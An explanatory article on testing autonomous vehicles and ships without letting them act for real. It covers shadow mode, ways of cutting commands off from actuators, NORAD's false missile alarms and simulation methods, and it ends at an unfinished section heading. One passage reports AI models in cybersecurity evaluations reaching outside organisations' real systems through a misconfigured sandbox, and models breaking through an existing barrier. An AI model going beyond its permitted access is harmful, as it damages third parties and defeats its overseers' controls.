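# Shadow mode and simulated controls: testing autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft before they act for real

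## What stands between a command and the machine

Engineers who write software to steer a car, ship or aircraft want to know what it would do before they let it control the vehicle. They can run the software as if it were in charge but send its commands to a simulated vehicle, to a log, or to a person who decides whether to follow them. Such an arrangement is a buffer, which keeps the commands from moving the real machine directly while people judge them. Buffers go by many names, which can be confusing, and they differ considerably in what engineers can learn from them.

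### The control loop

A steered machine works in a loop. Sensors such as radars, cameras and satellite receivers measure the machine and its surroundings. Decision software uses the measurements to work out what is happening and what to do, then issues a command, such as ten degrees of rudder to starboard. At this point the command is only a message. An actuator turns it into motion by moving the rudder (or, in other machines, a car's brake or an aircraft's control surface). The plant, which is the control engineer's word for the controlled machine together with the physics it obeys, then responds. A loaded ferry turns slowly, and wind and current push on it as well. The sensors measure the new heading, and the loop repeats.

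For testing, it helps to treat the actuator as separate from the plant, because the obvious place to cut the control loop is just before the actuator. Control textbooks often count the actuator as part of the plant.

Safety engineers further divide the software. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of slides on a method of hazard analysis, separates the control algorithm, which picks the action, from the process model, the stored picture of the machine's state that the algorithm uses. In one example from the slides, a spacecraft computer disables a thruster while the craft is still in the air because the process model has the wrong location for the craft. The algorithm may have done exactly what its programmers intended. A record of the commands alone would show that this one was bad but not why, so a useful test record also includes the process model.

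VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, defines a control action as a command that a controller gives to a controlled process or to another controller. Commands between controllers are common. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes ship software with a high-level planner, a mid-level collision-avoidance algorithm and a short-term one. For cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) distinguishes tactical functions, such as deciding whether to overtake, from operational functions, which make the small continual changes in steering, braking and acceleration. So a command may be a new route, a change of course or a rudder angle, depending on its place in the chain of controllers. A buffer can interrupt the chain at any of these points, and the test then covers nothing downstream of it.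 If engineers intercept the change of course, they learn nothing about how well the autopilot would have turned it into rudder angles.

### A ferry and a cargo ship

Suppose a car ferry with new collision-avoidance software is crossing a strait under a human master, and a cargo ship approaches from starboard on a crossing course. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), as *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) summarises them, a give-way vessel has to keep out of the other's way, and a stand-on vessel should hold its course and speed. The ferry gives way because the cargo ship is on its starboard side. The software proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard, which would take the ferry behind the cargo ship.

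Rule 8 of the regulations, which *Aeolus Ocean* (2023) reproduces, calls for an alteration large enough to be readily apparent to the other vessel by eye or by radar, and one that leads to passing at a safe distance. It discourages a string of small alterations and requires a vessel to slow down or stop where necessary to avoid a collision or gain time. It gives no figure in degrees or metres, and *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* points out that the 41 rules contain no specific, measurable quantities for deciding whether a particular manoeuvre complied. The master might therefore slow down for the same cargo ship instead of turning, and a panel of experienced navigators might approve of either choice.

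If the ferry does nothing, the cargo ship, as the stand-on vessel, may take action itself and at some point must. A test in which the cargo ship sails on whatever the ferry does leaves out this response.

The example is realistic, since Rolls-Royce and the Finnish operator Finferries developed the *Falco*, which *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* describes as the world's first autonomous car ferry.

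### Three choices that fix a buffer

Anyone setting up a buffer for the ferry has to decide where the software's inputs come from, where its commands go, and whether the surroundings react to those commands.

The inputs can be synthetic, recorded or live. With synthetic inputs, a computer generates the radar picture. Engineers can stage the same cargo ship in fog a thousand times, but the picture contains only what someone thought to include. A recording of an earlier crossing contains real radar clutter and traffic, but commands issued during the replay cannot change the ferry's recorded track. Live inputs come from the ship's sensors as it sails and reflect the traffic and conditions in the strait that day.

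Some tests mix real and simulated elements, such as a real vehicle driving among simulated traffic. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) classifies each element of a test bench for automated vehicles separately as simulated, emulated or real. An emulated element is a physical stand-in, such as a balloon shaped like a car. It deserves its own class because a sensor may register a balloon differently from either a real car or a simulated one.

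The commands can go to a simulator, which calculates the resulting motion, or to a log, which only stores them. They can also go to a person as advice, or to a gate that passes or blocks each command before it reaches the actuators.

The third choice is whether the system's commands change what it senses next. Tests in which they do are called closed-loop, and tests in which they don't are called open-loop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which lays down how authorities approve driverless vehicles, defines both terms for virtual testing. It defines closed-loop testing as using a virtual environment in which simulated objects respond to the system's actions, and gives a system interacting with a recorded traffic situation as an example of open-loop testing. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 changed several other definitions but not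 these two.

The term "open-loop" may confuse readers who know some control theory. An open-loop *controller* acts without measuring the result, like a timer that switches a heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Software in an open-loop *test* may measure constantly, but its commands don't affect the measurements.

Live inputs complicate this slightly. Suppose a ferry's software runs on live radar and commands a 30-degree turn, but the command only goes to a log, and the master, who is steering, slows the ferry down instead. The software then computes its next command from the radar picture of a slower ferry. The feedback loop is closed, but through the master's actions rather than the software's commands. The software never receives data from the situation its turn would have produced, so finding out how that turn would have ended requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what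 would have happened had the ferry carried out a different command.

### The arrangements side by side

Six arrangements cover most of practice.

| Arrangement | Inputs | Where the commands go | Do the surroundings react to them? | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Synthetic, sometimes recorded | A simulated vehicle | Yes, unless the traffic is a replay | Where a command leads, collisions included | Anything the models leave out |
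| Hardware-in-the-loop | Synthetic signals, fed to the real control computer | A simulated plant, through the computer's real connections | Yes, as a rule | Faults of timing, interfaces and computing hardware | How the real plant and real traffic depart from the models |
| Shadow mode | Live | A log | No | What the software would command in real conditions | Where those commands would have led |
| Advisory mode | Live | A person | Only if the person follows the advice | Which proposals an operator accepts, and how those turn out | How the rejected proposals would have turned out |
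| Supervised operation | Live | The actuators, with a person ready to override | Yes | Real consequences | What would have followed had the person not stepped in |
| Run-time check | Live | A gate, then the actuators or a fallback | Yes, to whatever the gate lets through | Which commands fail the check, and how the machine behaves on the rest | Hazards that the check's own model omits |

In pure simulation, a simulated ferry makes the proposed turn, a simulated cargo ship responds, and a mistake does no damage. With hardware-in-the-loop, the ferry's actual control computer sends the order for the turn as it would at sea, and a connected simulator calculates how the hull would swing. In shadow mode, the system logs the turn with a time stamp while the master takes a different action (some forms of silent testing add a simulated ferry that follows the logged order). In advisory mode, a display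 on the bridge shows the turn, and the master orders it or ignores it. Under supervised operation, the real ferry turns while the master watches with the override within reach. A run-time check compares the turn with a model of the ship and the traffic before the rudder receives the order. If the turn fails the check, the ferry carries out a fallback, a simple and trusted manoeuvre such as slowing to a stop.

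The table includes supervised operation for comparison. It does not meet the definition of a buffer, because the commands move the ship immediately and a person judges them afterwards, possibly too late. The run-time check is unusual because it stays in place permanently, even after the trials end.

No arrangement offers live inputs, real consequences and freedom from risk together. Shadow mode uses live inputs from the real strait and endangers nobody as long as its commands stay disconnected from the ferry, but those commands have no consequences to observe. Simulation produces consequences, but they are only as realistic as the models behind them. Steimle and colleagues note that a simulation model captures only the attributes its developers or users thought relevant to its purpose. A model of the ferry's hull that is adequate for a gentle turn in calm water may be useless for a hard turn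 in a gale.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is one of several kinds of in-the-loop testing that the European Commission defines. In model-in-the-loop testing, engineers test an algorithm in an abstract software framework on an ordinary computer. Software-in-the-loop testing also runs on an ordinary computer but uses executable code, which may be very close to the final version. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the final software on the final hardware of a vehicle sub-system. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a whole real vehicle, on a test bed or a track, into a partly virtual environment. Each step replaces something simulated with something real. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how companies test automated driving, described in-the-loop testing, proving grounds and public roads as complementary sources of evidence.

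Advisory mode is an especially appealing intermediate stage at sea. *COLREGs-Informed RRT\* for Collision Avoidance of Marine Crafts* (2021) presents collision avoidance as part of a decision-support system, in which the software plans a deviation from the route and the navigator decides whether to follow it.

A single machine can also move between rows. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with four modes. In the first, the added computers are unpowered and disconnected from the car's own sensors and actuators, so it works as an ordinary car. In the second, "measurement driving", the added sensors and computers run while all actuator interfaces stay electronically separated, which is shadow mode. In the third, the software steers on public roads within limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override it. The fourth, for closed testing areas only, lifts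 the acceleration limits and allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour.

### One thing with four names, and one name for two things

*EDGAR* uses the term "ghost mode" for running the software during measurement driving. Other writers call it shadow mode, silent testing or passive mode. All four terms mean roughly that the software runs on live inputs but the machine does not carry out its commands. Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, described shadow mode in 2019 as a system "working passively in the background" that makes hypothetical driving decisions, which engineers then compare with what the human driver did. The reference list of *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) includes both research papers on "silent testing" and popular articles on Tesla's "shadow" testing.

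The purposes of shadow mode vary more than its mechanism. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats it mainly as a way to select data. While Tesla's customers drive, software in the car picks out moments worth sending back for training. The paper also applies the name to an offline variant that searches data already on a server. Pauly mentions the search for unusual cases too, but adds a second use, evaluating and demonstrating safety. The second use places far greater demands on the same log, because a developer can miss most unusual moments when looking for training data, but not when trying to show that the software is safe.

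The term "shadow driving" can mislead. In *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, DeKort (2019) attacks a practice in which a human on a public road cedes control to the system under test and tries to intervene if something goes wrong. In the table's terms, this is supervised operation. His objection, that the human may not react in time, does not apply to a system whose commands are only logged. A reader who sees "shadow" in a test report should therefore check whether the human or the system was steering.

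### Where a result holds, and what it supports

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For vehicles, the European Commission lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The ferry's domain might be one crossing, in daylight, without ice, below a stated wind strength. Suppose its software spends the summer in shadow mode, and its logged turns look sensible to every navigator who reviews them. The log provides little evidence of how the software would handle conditions that didn't occur that summer, such as January ice in the strait. If the owner has declared a domain that includes winter, part of that domain remains untested.

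Developers write a safety case to argue from such a log that the system should be allowed to steer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines this as an ordered argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a collection of test documents is not enough without an explicit argument for how each one supports the claim. For the ferry, the claim might be that the software can safely order turns on this crossing in summer with a master on the bridge. The shadow log would be evidence, and the declared domain would be part of the context. The argument would have to explain why the turns in the log, which no ship carried out, are a reason to trust the next turn the software orders.

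The United Nations rules for driverless cars, adopted on 24 June 2026, follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

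## Cutting commands off from the actuators, and how the cut fails

The ferry's shadow log can support a safety case only if none of the logged orders reached the rudder. If some did, untested software was steering a ship carrying passengers. The log would also be misleading, because the recorded track would combine the master's steering with the software's without distinguishing them. Engineers therefore need to know exactly where the path from software to actuator is cut and what could reconnect it.

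### Where to interrupt the path

The earliest place to cut commands off is inside the planning software. The planner works out a new course, and the program writes it to a file instead of passing it to the code that produces steering orders. This requires no change to the ship or car, but it leaves that code untested, and a programmer may have confused port with starboard or degrees with radians there.

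Engineers can also make the cut on the vehicle's data network. Cars commonly use a controller area network (CAN), a pair of wires that connects many small computers and carries every message to all of them. In the *EDGAR* research car, a converted Volkswagen van, the added computers send their commands over CAN to a gateway, which translates them for the van's original electronics. The connections include the steering wheel, throttle and brake pedals, gearbox and turn indicators. If engineers block the commands at the gateway, the software upstream still runs in full, and they can record each finished message as it arrives.

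The last place to cut off commands is the actuator's own controller, the small computer that receives a requested steering angle and drives the motor. Engineers may be able to set it to accept requests without driving the motor. The test then also covers the network and any checks the controller makes, such as rejecting an angle that is too large. But a single device, usually from an outside supplier, is then all that prevents a command from moving the actuator.

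A late cut can also cause what control engineers call integrator wind-up. Steering software is designed for the measured angle to follow its orders, but in a silent test the angle follows the human's steering. A common type of controller adds up the error over time and keeps increasing its order until the error disappears. Suppose the ferry's software calculates a heading two degrees to starboard of the one the master is holding, and adds 0.01 degrees of rudder per second for each degree of error. After ten minutes it is ordering 12 degrees of extra rudder, although nothing is wrong with it. By then the logged rudder angles are meaningless, and if someone handed the rudder to the software, the ferry would swerve. Engineers can prevent this by continually resetting the accumulated sum to match the real rudder. They can also feed the software a simulated rudder angle, though the system could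 recognise a test from any mismatch with the ship's real motion.

Cutting commands on one network does not stop outputs that leave by another. The van in *EDGAR* has lights around its roof that signal to people outside, which the computers control over USB rather than the CAN. It also carries a radio for exchanging messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. If software in shadow mode turned on the roof lights or broadcast an intended turn while the driver went straight on, other road users might respond to a manoeuvre that never happened. Engineers therefore have to list every output, including those that move no part of the vehicle, before they decide where to cut.

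### How strong the cut is

The weakest cut is a software flag, a stored value that the program checks before it sends a command. The flag is part of the software being tested, so a programming error, a wrong configuration file or a restart that restores a default value can let commands through. A new version may also contain a second route to the network, written by a programmer who didn't know about the flag.

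A missing write permission is stronger because a separate component, such as the operating system or the gateway, refuses the command. A bug in the planner can't override that refusal, but an administrator could grant the permission by mistake. CAN needs particular care because a classic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so any device that can transmit on the bus can send what looks like a steering command. Engineers can put the computer under test on a separate network segment behind a gateway. They can also stop it from transmitting by setting its network chip to listen only or leaving the transmit wire unconnected.

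Electrical separation means opening the circuit with a relay or unplugging a cable. A software error then can't send a message to the actuators, unless software also controls the relay. However, relays can stick, and a mechanic can plug a cable back in. In a test report, "electronically separated" might describe an open relay or a disabled chip, which fail in different ways. A careful report names the device and gives its state after a power failure. A relay that needs current to close the circuit will open when the power fails, which is the safe outcome.

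Engineers can combine two cuts, but the second adds little protection if both can fail for the same reason. For example, if a flag and a permission rule depend on the same configuration file, one wrong entry can disable both.

### EDGAR's four driving modes

Set side by side, the van's four modes show how the separations change as software gains authority.

| Mode | Added computers | Electronically separated | Limits on the software's commands |
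|---|---|---|---|
| Series vehicle | Without power | The van's own sensors and its actuators | None needed |
| Measurement driving | Running, with the added sensors | All actuator interfaces | None needed |
| Autonomous mode, on public roads | Running | Nothing | Maximum speed, acceleration, deceleration, sideways acceleration and steering rate |
| High-dynamic mode, in testing areas only | Running | Nothing | No software limits on acceleration, deceleration or sideways acceleration; full steering rate available |

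In series mode, two barriers protect the driver. The computers have no power, and they are electronically separated from the brakes. In measurement driving, the mode used for shadow running, the computers are powered, so only the electronic separation prevents the running software from reaching the brakes.

In autonomous mode, the software's commands reach the actuators, and the limits restrict how sharply a wrong command can move the van, which gives the safety driver more time to react. Suppose the software wrongly steers towards the next lane. With sideways acceleration capped at 1 metre per second squared, the van moves half a metre sideways in the first second and two metres in two seconds. At 4 metres per second squared, it moves two metres in the first second, when the driver has hardly begun to react.

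A limit on deceleration is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. It protects the car behind from needless hard braking, but it can also block a necessary stop. The human then has to brake in time, as in the fatal 2018 crash of a test car whose emergency braking Uber had suppressed.

### Disturbance without a command

A shadow system can affect the live one without sending it anything. Suppose an older version of the software drives a car while a new version runs in shadow mode. Both need the camera images, and both write logs. If they run on the same computer, they also share its processors and memory, and a shadow program that gradually uses up the memory can slow the driving program or make it crash. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 2.8 metres further before stopping if the braking command arrives a tenth of a second late.

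Separate computers solve much of this, but they usually still share a network. *EDGAR* warns that the combined sensor data can overload the network or delay urgent messages unless engineers manage the traffic. The van has eight roof cameras of one type, each able to deliver 50 images a second at 1920 by 1200 pixels. At one byte per pixel, each camera produces about 0.9 gigabits a second, and all eight produce 7.4. The link to each of the two main computers can carry 40 gigabits a second, so the average load is modest. Overloads and delays are more likely when many images arrive at the same instant, or when a program copies the whole stream elsewhere for logging.

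The van's network did not guarantee delivery times when the paper appeared, although its central switch supports the functions needed to do so. The paper cites an industry class for the most urgent traffic, which requires a delay under 2 milliseconds across seven hops from device to device, varying by less than 125 microseconds.

The prototype equipment also shares a power supply and a clock. The van's alternator can supply about 1.5 kilowatts for all of it. The added sensors get their time from one of the two main computers. If a shadow program crashed that computer, each sensor would have to rely on its own clock, and their measurements could drift out of sync.

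In measurement driving, a human drives the van through its original electronics, so most of these disturbances would spoil the log but not affect the driving. The risk is greater when the live driver is also software. The live system can also interfere with the shadow system. If engineers give the live system priority, the shadow system may lose images at busy moments and produce poor commands, a problem that would disappear once it controlled the vehicle.

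### Test data in a live channel

Simulated inputs can also leak into real systems. A simulated ship created for a test bench might appear on a real bridge display, and the officer on watch might change course to avoid it. The best-documented leak of this kind happened in a missile warning system, where the consequences could have been far worse.

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation, watches for attacks on the continent. On 9 November 1979, its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, indicated a mass missile raid. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the alarm to test scenario data that had accidentally entered the online warning computers. At the time, NORAD was testing software on the live system.

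Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to the president. The duty staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Fighters and the airborne command post took off. Within a minute, officers at other headquarters had noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites did not confirm the launches. Because some sensor data reached them by paths that avoided the contaminated computers, the officers were able to conclude in under six minutes that the attack was false. A ferry's officers would have the same protection only if at least one radar display did not depend on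 the network that carries the test data.

Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that testers could not reproduce the failure in the machine concerned, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Brown first forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. He told the president that this had ruled out a recurrence. NORAD then spent $16 million on an offsite copy of the warning system so that testing could move off the live computers. GAO thought the copy would prevent another such alarm. It is the stronger measure because it works even when somebody forgets the rule.

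In a less dramatic case at sea, simulated boats appeared in real traffic data. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and public websites gather these broadcasts from contributors' receivers. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, though the shore antennas that had supposedly received them have a range of about 60 miles at most. The boats came from simulated races in 2019 and 2020. Someone had fed their invented positions into a public AIS site, which displayed them beside real traffic. Such sites also pass data to other providers.

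The radio link between ships was unaffected, so the invented fleet was unlikely to disturb anyone's navigation at the time. Collision-avoidance software using AIS data from the ferry's own receiver would never have encountered it. But software tested on a commercial provider's recorded traffic might have manoeuvred around the non-existent yachts, and engineers could then have counted those manoeuvres as experience with real yachts.

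Global Fishing Watch also found suspected false tracks for nearly a hundred naval vessels and confirmed 15 of them by comparing positions with satellite images. It hypothesizes that a simulator program produced these tracks too. They were carefully made to look plausible, which suggests deliberate deception, so they are weak evidence of leaks from testing.

### Modes and settings

Despite Brown's rule about coordination, test data entered the warning system again four months after the first alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memos, describes two incidents on consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, during simulation tests at a radar site that was not yet operational, the site's computer classed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, in a test involving warning satellites, an operator at a ground station in Australia put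 a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. The memos differ on who was at fault. One attributes the error to the operator in Australia, and the other attributes it to Buckley, in the United States, and says that the Australian station received a wrong instruction.

The organisers of the second test had given all participants 72 hours' notice, lit warning lights in the command post and kept a voice line open between the sites. Everyone concerned recognised the error at once, and no military forces reacted in either incident. These precautions worked because people saw the data before it had any effect. They would help much less in a vehicle, where a stray command could turn the steering motor before anyone saw it.

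A vehicle with several driving modes has the same weakness. Someone may select the wrong mode, or the display may show measurement driving while a relay is still set to autonomous mode. An indicator would reveal this mismatch if it were connected to the relay itself rather than just repeating the driver's selection.

In other cases the people running a test believe that a barrier exists when it does not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the AI company's test instructions told its models they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left access open in the environment of a contractor, Irregular. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. The first two organisations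 it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside company's service after what Meta called a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The case came to light through a press report, which Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026). Google's case became public last. Irregular says that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were a single issue and that it informed the companies in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). OpenAI also had a different kind of failure, in which models broke through a barrier that did exist, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly treats it separately.

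### Testing the cut itself

Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The equivalent on a vehicle is to deliberately try to get a command through to the actuators. Engineers can do this with a marker command, which is harmless and easy to recognise in the records.

On the ferry, the testers would work at the berth with the water around the rudder clear. With the software still connected, they would order three degrees of rudder and check that the rudder moves. Then they would make the cut and send the same order again. A recorder on the software's side of the cut should show the order, a recorder on the far side should show nothing, and the reading from the rudder's position sensor should not change. The connected trial is needed because a motionless rudder might only mean that the steering gear doesn't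 respond to orders that small. The recorder on the software's side confirms that the software sent the order.

Choosing the marker involves a compromise between safety and a realistic test. NORAD had another pair of false alerts on 3 and 6 June 1980, which GAO traces to routine messages for checking communication lines. These messages had the same format as real attack warnings, with the number of missiles normally set to zero, and a faulty component began inserting other numbers. NORAD switched to standard communications test messages, added programs to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and installed a display of what it was sending. The incident is a reason to use a marker that nobody could mistake for a real order. But a gateway might block an unfamiliar format and still let genuine steering orders through, so the test would pass even though the cut had failed. For this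 check, the marker has to look like a real order, and the safety has to come from the small angle and the stationary ship.

A successful marker test on the steering doesn't show that the throttle, brakes or radio are also cut off, so engineers have to repeat the test for each output. They also need to run it during start-up, after a restart, after a loss of power and while changing modes, because that is when default settings return. If there are two barriers, they can disable one and check whether the other still blocks commands. Sending the same marker a hundred times under the same conditions adds little, because a wrong setting usually gives the same result every time.

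To check for interference, engineers measure how quickly the live system responds with the shadow system off, with it running, and with it under the heaviest load they can create. The longest delay matters more than the average, because a single late braking command can cause a collision. Engineers can run this test first on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, where they can overload the network without endangering anyone. The rig described in *EDGAR* has the same types of network switch, main computers and master clock as the van.

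These checks cover only the configuration tested, and a later software update or replaced cable can invalidate them. During the trial, a monitor can compare the rudder's movements with orders from the wheel and the ordinary autopilot, and sound an alarm if the rudder moves without an order. SC Media recommends recording the version and configuration used in every AI evaluation, in case the tester discovers a fault months later. With such a record, if someone found in October that a setting had been wrong since an August update, the ferry's owner could discard the crossings logged after the update and keep the earlier ones.

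## Simulated vehicles and surroundings, and how far their results carry over

Once engineers have disconnected the ferry's software from the rudder, they can connect the software to a simulated rudder. A simulator calculates how the ferry would have turned and what its radar would then have shown, and sends that radar picture back to the software. What engineers can learn depends on how well the simulator represents the ferry, its sensors, the weather and the other ships.

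### Building the virtual side

The ferry model is a set of equations of motion. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for training navigation software, with three ship models. The most detailed covers forward, sideways and turning motion. Its equation for sideways motion is m(v̇ + ur) = Y_H + Y_P + Y_R. The left side is the ship's mass m times its sideways acceleration, which includes a term, ur, that arises because the ship is turning as it moves forward. The right side is the sum of the sideways forces from the water on the hull, from the propeller and from the rudder. Each force depends on coefficients that differ from hull to hull.

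A much simpler alternative, the Nomoto model, calculates only how the rate of turn responds to the rudder. Its basic form is T ṙ + r = K δ, where r is the rate of turn, δ is the rudder angle, and K and T are constants for the ship. If K is 0.05 per second, ten degrees of rudder eventually turns the ferry at half a degree per second. If T is 20 seconds, the ferry reaches about 63% of that rate after 20 seconds. The equation omits sideways drift and loss of speed in the turn, which matter little for a small change of course but a great deal for a hard turn close to another ship.

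The sensor model converts the true positions of everything in the simulation into what the radar or satellite receiver would report. A crude model passes on those positions unchanged, while a better one adds errors, delays and missed detections, though engineers have to decide how large and how frequent to make them.

Cui and colleagues concentrate on the current when they simulate weather. They pick a main direction and a peak strength at random for each training run, let the strength vary between 80% and 100% of the peak, and add a small random disturbance. They chose this model because currents near the shore often keep a steady direction for short periods. It doesn't cover a tide that turns halfway through a crossing.

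Other traffic is the hardest part to simulate accurately, because people steer it. In *Sim2Sea*, the moving obstacles follow fixed loops at constant speed and do not react to the ship under test. The test is still closed-loop, but in such a simulation the cargo ship from the ferry example would never slow down or turn away.

The simulator advances all of this in time steps, calculating the forces and then moving every ship a little. If the program checks for contact only at the end of each step, it can miss a collision when the steps are long. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 10 metres per second, cover 100 metres between them in five seconds, so with five-second steps one could pass through the other undetected. Cui and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole path that the ship sweeps out between steps.

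Short simulation steps take more computing time, but graphics processors have greatly reduced it. Cui and colleagues simulated 65,536 ships at once through 50 commands, with ten physics steps per command, in 0.028 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Their slowest setup, which used an ordinary server processor, took about 20 seconds.

### Co-simulation, one step at a time

A ferry's hull, steering gear and avoidance software usually come from different companies, and some companies will not share their source code. In co-simulation, each company supplies a model that hides its code but has labelled inputs and outputs. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, package their models using the Functional Mock-up Interface standard. A program called an orchestrator runs the models together and passes values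 between them at set times.

The rule for passing values is u(t) = L y(t). Here y(t) lists everything the models put out at time t, u(t) lists everything they take in, and L is a matrix that records which output goes to which input. Suppose the ferry consists of four models. The hull puts out the true heading, the compass a measured heading, the avoidance software a rudder order, and the steering gear the angle the rudder has actually reached. L then looks like this:

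| Input of | True heading (hull) | Measured heading (compass) | Rudder order (software) | Rudder angle (steering gear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering gear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At some moment the true heading is 90.0 degrees, the compass reads 90.3, the software is ordering 10 degrees of rudder, and the rudder has reached 4 degrees. The orchestrator collects these four numbers and multiplies them by L, which sends 4 to the hull, 90.0 to the compass, 90.3 to the software and 10 to the steering gear. Each model then runs on its own for, say, half a second, treating its input as constant. In that time the steering gear might move the rudder to 5.2 degrees. The orchestrator then collects the new outputs and starts again.

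The matrix shows what a buffer does. If engineers change the 1 in the steering gear's row to 0 and supply the master's order there instead, the software still runs but no longer steers, so the test becomes open-loop.

It also shows how a small wiring mistake can make the software look better than it is. If someone connects the hull to the rudder order instead of the rudder angle, the simulated ferry still turns the right way and the output looks normal. But the ferry responds as though the rudder moved instantly, so every avoidance manoeuvre starts a few seconds too early. The multiplication also passes on numbers without their units, so a model that expects radians will accept 10 degrees as 10 radians unless someone checks the units.

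The interval between exchanges also adds error. In the simple scheme above, a change in the true heading reaches the compass at once, the software after one interval, the steering gear after two and the hull after three. With half-second intervals, this adds 1.5 seconds to the simulated ferry's reaction time, during which it travels 15 metres at 10 metres per second. A test engineer can halve the interval and repeat the run. If the passing distance changes noticeably, the original interval was too long.

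### Choosing tests when there are too many to run

Suppose an encounter depends on ten quantities, such as the cargo ship's speed and bearing, the wind and the radar error. Testing every combination of five values for each would take about 9.8 million runs. At one second per run, that would take 113 days and cover only encounters between two ships in one strait.

Engineers can sample combinations at random, or use a method such as Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each quantity's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. Sampling works well for measuring how performance changes on average, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If one combination in 10,000 leads to a collision, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random runs will produce no collisions.

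In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) tested how much sensing error an avoidance system can tolerate. Their simulated ship, which handles according to a standard ferry model, meets one other vessel in open, calm water. At each step, a sensing module adds a random error to the other vessel's true position, the avoidance algorithm plans a track from the result, and a steering module follows the track. They ran each encounter 1,000 times at each level of error.

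With perfect sensing, the ferry passed a crossing vessel at an average of 358 metres. When the typical position error (the standard deviation) reached 8 metres, the average fell to about 330. In a head-on meeting, the average fell less, from 374 metres to about 365, and only when the typical error exceeded 15 metres. The distances also became more variable in both situations. An owner who wanted an average of at least 340 metres in this crossing could therefore require the radar supplier to keep position errors well under 8 metres. Løvoll and colleagues have this use in mind.

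The losses look small, but the study also counted course changes larger than ten degrees. Even with perfect sensing, the ferry made about seven in the crossing and three in the head-on meeting, and the numbers rose with the error. An officer on the other ship would find it hard to tell what the ferry was doing if it altered course seven times, and Rule 8 discourages such repeated changes. The researchers attribute the higher number in the crossing to a likely weakness in their chosen algorithm.

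They acknowledge that their simulated errors are not based on measurements of any real radar. A real tracker can also be wrong in the same direction for minutes at a time, or lose the ship altogether, and we can learn little about either from random scatter around the true position. The method seems sound, but the figure of 8 metres holds only for this algorithm in this crossing.

Falsification looks for failures directly. Engineers write down a property, such as "the ferry never comes within 100 metres of another ship", and a program searches for a combination of settings that breaks it. One counterexample proves that the property does not hold, but finding none proves very little, because the search may have missed the settings that cause a failure.

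Falsification can also turn up absurd failures, such as a cargo ship that spins on the spot. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by searching for the most *likely* path to a failure. At each step the search program picks a disturbance x, such as a turn by the cargo ship, and a probability model gives the likelihood of that disturbance in the current situation s. The program tries to maximise Pr(x₁ | s₁) × Pr(x₂ | s₂) × …, on condition that the run ends in a collision. Three turns with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.001, so the program ranks them above a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001.

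Usually the search program is itself a learning system. It receives a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the ships missed each other. The program can use this second penalty to identify which failed attempts came close.

### Ships that learn to collide

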